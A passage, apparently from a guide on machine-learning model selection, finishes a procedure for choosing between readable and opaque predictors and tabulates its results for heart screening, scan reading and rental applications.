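4. Work out the cost of errors. Measure how many flagged errors the reviewers actually fix, and calculate how many errors the builders would have to remove for the readable model to break even. Then give them a fixed period to remove errors, and count the result on new cases. If they fall short, use the opaque predictor with a confidence estimator, unless step 1 showed that somebody needs the basis of each answer.

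Applied to cases discussed so far, the procedure might give these results:

| Task | Access | Who must act | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart screening from a questionnaire | Full | Doctor who orders further tests | Additive model that abstains |
| Scans read by a purchased system | Answers and scores only | Doctor who rereads flagged scans | Confidence score, with a readable error classifier for finding patterns |
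| Scans read by a system built in-house | Full | Doctor who can verify concepts, and developer | Trial of a concept bottleneck model against the opaque predictor |
| Applications to rent a flat | Full | Applicant who may appeal | Rule list or additive model |

For the rental applications, step 1 rules out an opaque model even if it would make fewer errors. If no readable model is accurate enough, the landlord should leave the decision to a person who can give reasons for it.
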